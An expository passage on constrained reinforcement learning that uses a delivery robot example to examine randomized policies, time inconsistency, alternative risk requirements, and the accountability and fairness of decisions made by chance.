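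Their remedy applies to a class of risk measures that includes expected cost but not variance. The agent carries its remaining risk allowance as part of the state, much as in McMahan's method for chance constraints, so its later choices are optimal for the allowance it has left. For the delivery robot, the allowed probability of losing the parcel would be 0.10 before the draw, 0.20 after drawing the fast route and 0.02 after drawing the slow one. The last two average 0.10 with weights of 4/9 and 5/9. A robot that keeps this record has no reason to draw again. This makes the plan consistent over time, but a parcel on the fast route still arrives with probability 0.80.

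### After the first violation

A guarantee on the whole run also affects what the agent does after it fails. The robot with two legs, described earlier, stops taking care once it strays into the forbidden area, and Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in larger problems.

In the first of their two vehicle experiments, the vehicle had to stay out of the forbidden area for the whole run with probability 0.9. They compared their policy, which was penalized once per failed run, with one penalized for every step in the area. They adjusted both penalties until each policy was safe in 90 percent of runs, which gave 12,645 per failed run and 8,205 per step. The vehicle with the per-step penalty left the area as fast as possible after entering it. The vehicle with the one-time penalty kept driving through, because further steps there added no penalty. Its average cost was 7,260, about 4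 percent lower than the other's 7,580. Both policies were equally safe by the agreed measure, so the lower cost doesn't come from a more accurate estimate of risk.

Their fisheries experiment shows more clearly why someone might object. The task was to catch as much fish as possible in 100 time steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more throughout, with probability at least 0.75. Below 13 units, the simulated stock almost never recovered, even without fishing. The policy with a single penalty fished harder early on, and when the stock was close to collapse, it tried to catch whatever remained. It caught 130.13 units on average, about 7 percent more than the 121.69 caught by the policy with a repeated penalty.

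The repeated penalty did not protect the fish either. A late collapse incurs fewer penalties, so the policy fished cautiously until near the end and then crashed the stock. A penalty for each unsafe step changes when the agent takes risks, but may not produce the behaviour the designer intended.

Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies may be "controversial" in many applications, because the controller sometimes breaks the constraint on purpose to lower its expected cost. They say the formulation suits systems that return to their initial state after each run, repeat the task endlessly, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken. The delivery robot meets these conditions, because it returns to the depot and cannot lose the same parcel twice. A real fishery doesn't, because nobody can reset a collapsed stock and the loss continues long after the season ends.

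If further violations do harm, the designer can add that harm to the cost and keep the constraint on the whole run. For the robot on the two-leg route, careful driving costs 5 and lowers the chance of straying by 0.2. Driving carefully after a first stray is worthwhile if another stray does more than 25 units of harm. If the designer sets the cost of every stray, including the first, above 25, the robot always drives carefully on the second leg. It then stays safe in 90 percent of runs, above the required 81 percent, and no longer needs to randomize.

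### Other requirements and the need for chance

An operator who rejects the averaged guarantee has several alternatives, but not all of them eliminate randomization. The table applies some of them to the delivery robot and shows payoffs before any penalties.

| Requirement | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of parcels arrive over all runs | Slow with probability 5/9 | 6.67 |
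| Each parcel has a 90 percent chance once its route is known | Always slow | 4 |
| Every parcel arrives | None is feasible | None |
| In the worst fifth of runs, at least half of the parcels arrive | Slow with probability 5/9 | 6.67 |
| No threshold, penalty of 20 per lost parcel | Always fast | 10 |
| No threshold, penalty of 50 per lost parcel | Always slow | 4 |

The strictest option is a limit that must hold at every step. Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, gives the example of a drug treatment during which certain patient measurements must never leave a safe range. Such limits amount to a list of permitted actions in each state. Removing the forbidden actions, along with any that could lead to a state with no permitted action, leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy. The optimal policy therefore doesn't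 have to be random, though Gattami remarks that it may be. A learner that doesn't know the limits in advance has to break some of them to find out what they are.

A budget that must hold in every run also makes randomizing unnecessary, as McMahan and Zhu proved. McMahan explains that under such a budget, the agent only needs to know its state and how much it has spent to pick the best action that keeps the total within the budget. Expected cost also depends on what happens in the other branches, and randomizing lets the agent balance one branch against another. But a limit on every run may be impossible to meet when the environment can cause a failure, as with the 2 percent of parcels that go missing even on the slow route.

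If the limit concerns each run's long-run average, the agent may still randomize within the run. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) studies this case, in which the average cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. Suppose the delivery robot makes an endless series of trips and must deliver 90 percent of parcels in every series. A new draw before each trip meets this requirement because the shares even out over time, but with a single draw for the whole series, 4 in 9 series would stay at 80 percent forever. The dock robot can't return after leaving. It must be away at least half of the time in every run, so it always has to leave eventually, and its long-run average reward falls from 1/2 to 0.

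The effect of requiring the guarantee to hold from every state depends on how the designer defines the states. If the depot is the only state where the requirement applies, the robot can still take the slow route with probability 5/9. If "on the fast route" is also a state, the chance of arrival from that state is 0.80, so taking that route violates the requirement. A designer who wants to rule out the averaged guarantee therefore has to include the result of the draw in the state.

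Tail-average (CVaR) limits take account of how bad the worst runs are, but the robot may still need to randomize. Suppose each run delivers one parcel. If no more than 20 percent of runs fail, the worst fifth contains all the failures. Limiting the failure rate in that fifth to one half therefore limits the overall rate to 10 percent, and the robot needs the same coin flip as before.

Tail averages can also be inconsistent over time in the opposite direction from the delivery example. Suppose a run enters one of two states with equal probability. The cost is always 0 in the first state, and in the second it is 20 with probability 1/3 and −20 (a saving) with probability 2/3. In each state, the worst two thirds of outcomes average 0, which meets a limit of 0. Measured from the start, the worst two thirds are the outcomes that cost 20 (probability 1/6) and 0 (probability 1/2), and they average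 5, which breaks the limit. Chow and Pavone give an example of this type, in which the agent would reject at the start a plan that it would accept in every state it could reach next.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the threshold with a penalty on runs that exceed a cost budget. The agent tracks its accumulated cost, so a deterministic policy is enough. The form of the penalty determines whether the agent keeps limiting cost after it exceeds the budget. In one version, every run that exceeds the budget receives the same total penalty, whenever this happens, and the agent then has no reason to limit further cost. In another, the penalty is proportional to the excess, so each additional unit of cost still increases it.

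For each size of penalty, the resulting policy is also the best one under some limit on the probability of overspending, or on the expected excess if the penalty is proportional to the excess. But the operator can't choose that limit freely, just as no value of λ gives the delivery robot a loss rate of exactly 10 percent. This approach avoids randomizing by giving up the exact threshold, and an operator who insists on a threshold for the expected excess may need to randomize again.

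### What would decide the matter for an application

The number of runs used to check the guarantee matters most. Over 900 deliveries with a separate draw for each, the arrival rate falls below 88 percent only about 2 percent of the time, so a company shipping that many parcels gets roughly the rate it was promised. In a batch of ten, fewer than nine parcels arrive 26 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent if the robot always goes slow. The draws also have to be independent. If one draw sets the route for a whole fleet, all 900 parcels face the same risk, and the expected arrival rate is either 80 or 98 percent.

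For a task that happens only once, such as a spacecraft landing, there are no later runs to balance a risky one. The probability before the draw is still a real probability, and a team might accept it. A simple test is to ask the team beforehand whether it would draw again if the draw selected the riskier trajectory and there were still time to change course. If it would, its requirement applies after the draw, and the planner should exclude that trajectory from the start.

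The operator also needs to know who bears the losses. A company that owns all the parcels can set a late arrival against an early one, but a customer with a single parcel gains nothing from the safe delivery of someone else's. (The next section considers whether people accept being on the losing side of such a draw.)

The designer also has to measure how much harm a second violation does after the first. Once a parcel is lost, further violations do no harm, so a policy that stops taking care at that point loses nothing of value. When a vehicle has strayed among pedestrians, every further second may put someone else at risk. Even if the vehicle makes thousands of trips and an averaged limit is acceptable, its designer should penalize the time it spends in the forbidden area as well as limit how often it enters.

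## Whether a coin flip is acceptable when someone must answer for the decision

An operator who accepts a guarantee that holds only on average must still answer to the people who get the worse outcome. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári predicts complaints about accountability and explanation, which apply equally to a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees and to self-driving cars. Some of these complaints are about chance itself, while others would apply just as well to a fixed rule that takes the same risks.

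### Complaints about the draw

Suppose two customers send identical parcels on the same day, and the delivery robot randomly picks the slow route for one and the riskier fast route for the other. The rule treated the parcels alike in that each had a 5/9 chance of the slow route. But a customer whose parcel is lost is likely to care more that the other parcel was sent by the safer route.

The operator can explain why the odds are 5/9, but can give no reason why this parcel went fast and the other one slow. Courts take the lack of a reason seriously. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes two American cases. The Michigan Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge who had flipped a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas during a custody dispute. In New York City, a judge drew censure for flipping a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics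 objected to his method rather than his decision.

Random policies are also harder to certify than deterministic ones, which need one test per state. A tester must observe the robot's choice about 9,500 times to confirm, to within one percentage point and with 95 percent confidence, that it takes the slow route 5/9 of the time. If the choice arises in only 1 percent of runs, that requires about 950,000 runs, unless the tester can start runs at the point where the choice arises. A tester with access to the program could look up the odds, but would then have to trust that the robots on the road run the same program.

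The most serious charge is that the operator knowingly exposed some people to the riskier option. In every 900 deliveries, the robot loses about 80 parcels on the fast route. It would have lost only 8 if it had taken the slow route on those trips, so the operator chose not to prevent about 72 losses.

This charge also applies to policies that don't randomize. Suppose the operator gives up the coin and sends every parcel by the middle route from an earlier section, which has an arrival rate of 91 percent. About 81 of 900 parcels then get lost, compared with 90 under the coin and 18 if every parcel goes by the slow route, so the operator has still declined the safest option. The deterministic rule distributes the risk better, since every parcel faces a 9 percent chance of loss, whereas under the coin some face 20 percent and others 2 percent. An operator who objects to any avoidable risk has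 to send everything by the slow route, which leaves no choice to randomize.

### Official rules and duties of explanation

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen experts, headed by a former constitutional judge, to write guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules. In August 2017 the ministry announced that it would implement and enforce them, according to Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017). None of the rules mentions random choice, but several affect whether it is acceptable.

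When an accident is unavoidable, the Ethics Commission's rules forbid any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A draw with equal odds makes no distinction between people, so it satisfies the ban on distinctions more easily than a program that prefers to save the young. But the Commission also holds that a choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and that nobody can program it in an ethically unquestionable way. This objection also applies to a program that flips a coin.

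Another rule moves accountability from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the system, and to the bodies that decide infrastructure, policy and law. A manufacturer whose system randomizes is therefore accountable for the odds and cannot use chance as an excuse. The rules also call for programming guidance that is as transparent as possible, open to the public and subject to independent review. An operator could do this by publishing the threshold, the odds and the calculation that connects them. The rule on keeping records covers whether the driver or the system was in control, so it would not by itself require anyone to log the random draws.

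The commission's licensing rule requires that automated driving be expected to cause less harm than human driving across all journeys taken together. A threshold on the overall accident rate fits this requirement. But the rule also puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations, and randomly sending some passengers by a more dangerous road to save time is difficult to reconcile with that priority.

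Other duties concern the individual decision. For example, some laws require lenders to tell applicants why their loan was refused. Suppose a lender approves each applicant with a probability p that depends on their file. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves the loan if the number is below p. One applicant has p = 0.3, the computer draws 0.45, and the lender refuses the loan.

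An explanation can help this applicant detect an improper reason such as race, find out what to change before applying again, or correct a mistake in the file. The first two depend mainly on how the lender set p, which it can explain as well as it could explain a fixed rule. A record of the draw helps with correcting a mistake. If a wrongly recorded bankruptcy had lowered p from 0.6 to 0.3, the recorded draw of 0.45 shows that the lender would have approved the loan with the correct file. Without the record, the lender could only offer a new draw. But if the file is correct, the lender cannot explain why the draw was 0.45 rather than 0.25, which would have led to approval.

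### Lotteries between people with equal claims

Defenders of random choice reply that a lottery is sometimes the only fair procedure. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their argument on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she receive it, for example because of need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives each of them a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. If one claim is slightly stronger, he would give that person a slightly better chance.

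The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. Jain and colleagues adapt his example to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 0.99 probability of survival and the other with a 0.01 probability. Few people would call the result fair if the second patient won. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some of the goods directly to those with the strongest claims and holding a lottery for the rest among the people near the cut-off.

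For the delivery robot, this argument applies to choosing which parcels go slow, but not to choosing how many. If the operator has already settled on 500 slow places for 900 parcels, and the customers' claims are equal, a lottery is a fair way to hand out the places. But the argument does not justify having only 500, because the operator, unlike the hospital with too few kidneys, could end the shortage by sending every parcel slow and accepting a payoff of 4.

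It also matters whether the customers have claims or rights. Broome treats claims as comparative, so someone else's stronger claim can outweigh a customer's. A right directly determines what must be done, whatever other people are owed. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice on similar grounds, because a court must judge each defendant separately. If each customer has a right to a 90 percent chance of delivery, a draw that leaves some of them with 80 percent violates that right, even if the draw is fair.

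Even when a lottery would be fair, a different one may meet the threshold with a higher expected payoff. Suppose half of the robot's customers live near the depot and half live far away, and the robot must deliver 90 percent of all parcels. For both groups, the fast route has an arrival rate of 0.80 and a payoff of 10, while the slow route has an arrival rate of 0.98. The slow route's payoff is 4 for near customers and 1 for far ones.

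| Policy | Near parcels that go slow | Far parcels that go slow | Near arrival rate | Far arrival rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | All | 1/9 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 6.50 |
| Same odds for everyone | 5/9 | 5/9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.83 |

Going slow costs 6 for a near parcel and 9 for a far one, and it raises the chance of arrival equally for both. The best policy therefore sends every near parcel slow and randomizes only for the far ones, so far customers get much worse service. The odds of 1/9 come entirely from the operator's costs, not from any difference in the customers' claims. An operator who wants a fair lottery has to add a second constraint, such as a 90 percent rate for each group, and gives up about a tenth of the payoff.

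### Adversaries and repeated errors

Randomizing also protects against people who would exploit a known pattern, such as the thief in an earlier section who knows the robot's rota. However, the odds that meet a threshold at the lowest cost are not chosen to prevent theft. The best protection would be to take each route half of the time. With a threshold of 0.97, the robot takes the slow route on 94 percent of trips, so a thief who watches that route is nearly always in the right place. An operator who worries about theft should include it in the model, which may lead to different odds. If nobody is trying to predict the robot, this reason for randomizing does not apply.

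A third argument for chance is that a fixed rule can repeat the same mistake about the same people. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tool. Suppose ten employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranking. Three quarters of the applicants then get no interview anywhere, even if the ranking was wrong about some of them. If each employer instead independently drew a quarter of the applicants at random, only about 6 percent would get no interview.

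A pure lottery would ignore the differences between applicants, so Jain and colleagues simulated their compromise. Each employer gives half of its places to the strongest candidates and draws the rest by lot from those around the cut-off, with better odds for stronger claims. With places for a quarter of the candidates and normally distributed claims, this lowered the expected number of good choices by about 2 percent. When there were more than two employers, it also reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20 percent. Jain and colleagues then tested the compromise on Swiss records from 2003, where the aim was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Picking the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3 percent of the time, and filling half of the places by lot near the cut-off reduced that success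 rate by only 0.8 percent.

This argument applies to the robot better than the other two do, provided that the same people use the service repeatedly. If each customer sends a parcel every month and the operator permanently assigns customers to routes, those on the fast route lose an average of 2.4 parcels a year and those on the slow route 0.24. With a new draw for each parcel, each customer loses an average of 1.2, and the chance that all twelve of a customer's parcels take the fast route is about 1 in 17,000. But a rota for each customer would spread the risk even more evenly, so the argument supports varying the route, though not necessarily by coin flip. The argument doesn't apply to someone who sends a single parcel, or who lives far from the depot in the example above.

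The motives also differ. The employers in these simulations give up a little quality so that more people get a chance, whereas the delivery operator randomizes to earn more.

### Experiments on decisions by chance

Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with students at Dutch universities. In the first, doctors have one free intensive care unit for two people injured in a car accident. One is a 69-year-old woman who was not at fault, and the other is a 32-year-old man who caused the accident but has more years to live. One group judged the arguments, and 59 percent found them equally strong. Another group chose what to do, and only 17 percent chose to flip a coin. Many people who found the arguments equally strong would therefore still have picked a patient themselves.

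*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment, followed by two online surveys, on what people want from machines. In the experiment, students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 from a tedious task. A "decider" then had to take away the earnings of either one group member or two others, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds. The losses were real in one version and hypothetical in another. The surveys, both of Americans, were about a self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two, and about software that can send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients.

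| Experiment | Decision | People choosing | Share who chose chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keren and Teigen | One intensive care unit, two patients | 58 | 17% |
| Keren and Teigen | One kidney, two patients | 76 | 26% |
| Keren and Teigen | A better or a worse unit for each patient | 45 | 29% |
| Keren and Teigen | A play or a concert | 81 | 52% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues | Earnings of one person or two, hypothetical | 52 | 35% |
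| Bodenschatz and colleagues | Earnings of one person or two, real | 50 | 46% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues | Car, one pedestrian or two | 389 | 31% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues | One specialist, two patients | 372 | 51% |

The case in the third row is closest to that of the delivery robot. Both patients get treatment, but one unit offers an 80 percent chance of survival and the other 40 percent, so the coin decides only who faces the greater risk. Participants accepted this coin about as often as they did in the same experiment when there was only one unit (31 percent), although Keren and Teigen had expected people to find it less objectionable than a coin that decides who lives. This suggests that an operator cannot expect much sympathy by pointing out that the draw only changed the odds, at least when lives are at stake. For less serious matters, such as an evening out, about half accepted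 the coin.

When the third option for the intensive care unit was worded as "toss a coin", 30 percent of participants chose it, compared with 67 percent when it was to "use a random device" and 78 percent when it was to give both patients an equal chance. Yet when other participants ranked specific random procedures by fairness, they put the coin first more often than drawing names, picking a room number or asking a nurse. People seem to like the principle of equal chances more than any procedure that produces them.

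The wording also makes it hard to compare the two groups of experiments. The survey about the specialist adapted the kidney problem, with nearly the same ages and survival rates, and the share who chose chance rose from 26 to 51 percent. But the survey also replaced "toss a coin" with "a random draw", students with a broader group of Americans, and a kidney with a pandemic, so the rise doesn't establish that people accept randomness more readily from a machine than from a doctor. The effect of the word "coin" alone could account for the whole difference.

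Participants were more willing to accept a coin flip when they had a reason to distrust the person deciding. In the last experiment by Keren and Teigen, they rated a coin flip for the kidney at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but at 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. A delivery company suspected of favouring some customers might similarly gain trust by using a draw it cannot influence.

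Bodenschatz and colleagues find randomization "especially appealing" when the losses are real, but their evidence is weak, because with about 50 people in each version, a difference between 35 and 46 percent could easily be due to chance. They have better evidence that people did not randomize just to avoid deciding. Another 72 students divided 100 points for morality among three deciders, and half gave the most points to the one who had let the computer choose. That decider received 45.1 points on average, compared with 43.6 for the one who had taken money from a single person.

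People who randomized in these experiments accepted a worse average result, since the fair draw harms 1.5 people on average and taking money from one person harms only one. The delivery operator, by contrast, randomizes to get a better average result than any permitted fixed choice gives. Neither Keren and Teigen nor Bodenschatz and colleagues asked about a draw meant to save the operator money. Someone who chooses a draw out of respect for every person involved may well reject one meant to save money.

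People can also approve of a random decision without wanting to live with it. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail*, an online survey of 330 people, found that respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, but slightly more of them preferred machines to follow ethical rules.

Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers a case much closer to a constrained problem. Many people agree that a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save several others, but they do not want to buy a car that would certainly sacrifice them. Both buyers and the public might accept a car that sometimes protects the passenger and sometimes the others. Suppose the car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians, and buyers insist on at least a 50 percent chance of survival. The policy with the fewest expected deaths is then to flip a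 fair coin, which kills two people on average. But under the Ethics Commission's rules, people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. If the pedestrians count as uninvolved, the car would break this rule every time the coin favoured the passenger.

### Verifiable draws, published odds and fixed rules

An operator can at least prove that a draw was honest. Bodenschatz and colleagues see this as an advantage of machines, because a person who flips a coin can cheat, whereas outsiders can check a machine's draw from its program code or from a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party controls. The code alone does not show that the operator used the first result, however. For that, the operator has to commit to the draw in advance:

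1. In the morning, the operator picks a secret seed for a pseudorandom generator and publishes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the seed but practically impossible to reproduce with a different one.
2. For each parcel, the program combines the seed with the parcel's number to compute a value between 0 and 1. The parcel goes slow if the value is below 5/9.
3. In the evening, the operator publishes the seed. Anyone can now check it against the hash and recompute every route.

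The thief learns nothing useful during the day, and the operator cannot change a route afterwards without leaving evidence. The operator can still cheat if they know the parcel numbers before choosing the seed. The chance that ten favoured parcels all go slow is (5/9)¹⁰, or about 1 in 357, so the operator could try a few hundred seeds and publish the hash of one that suits those customers. To prevent this, the program can combine the seed with a number that nobody knows in the morning, such as the result of a public lottery drawn later. Such an audit would show that nobody tampered with the draw, but it would not resolve a customer's complaint that the odds should have been different or that chance should not have decided at all.

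Publishing the odds deals with part of that complaint, since customers can then decide whether to accept them. The operator could also offer a guaranteed slow delivery for an extra charge of 6, which covers the difference in payoff. But if 30 percent of customers buy the guarantee and the operator still promises only a 90 percent arrival rate over all parcels, it needs to send the other parcels slow just 37 percent of the time, and their arrival rate drops to 86.6 percent. The operator therefore has to say whether the published rate applies to all parcels or only to those without a guarantee. Consent is also impossible for people who never chose the service, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

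Another approach replaces the coin flip with a fixed rule that aims for the same proportions. The operator can hash each parcel's number with a fixed public formula, scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, and send the parcel slow if the result is below 5/9. The same method works for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups such as "approve" and "refuse", if its training under constraints has produced probabilities instead of definite answers. The same input always gives the same output, so a tester can reproduce any decision. The overall share is only approximately right, as with a coin.

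This makes the decision repeatable but doesn't give a better reason for it. Two identical parcels can still go different ways because their numbers differ, and "your number gave 0.61" is no more satisfying than "the coin came up fast". A fixed formula can also be worse than a coin. If it uses the customer's number instead of the parcel's, four ninths of customers always get the riskier route, a repeated disadvantage that a new draw would avoid. If customers can choose their own numbers, those who know the formula can pick one that always gets the slow route.

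The operator could instead use a feature that people recognize, such as weight in the earlier example, where the lightest parcels go slow. Similar parcels then get similar treatment, except close to the cut-off, and each customer can learn why a parcel went fast. But if weight is unrelated to the cost or the risk, this explanation is accurate but doesn't justify the decision, and customers who regularly send heavy parcels always bear the greater risk.
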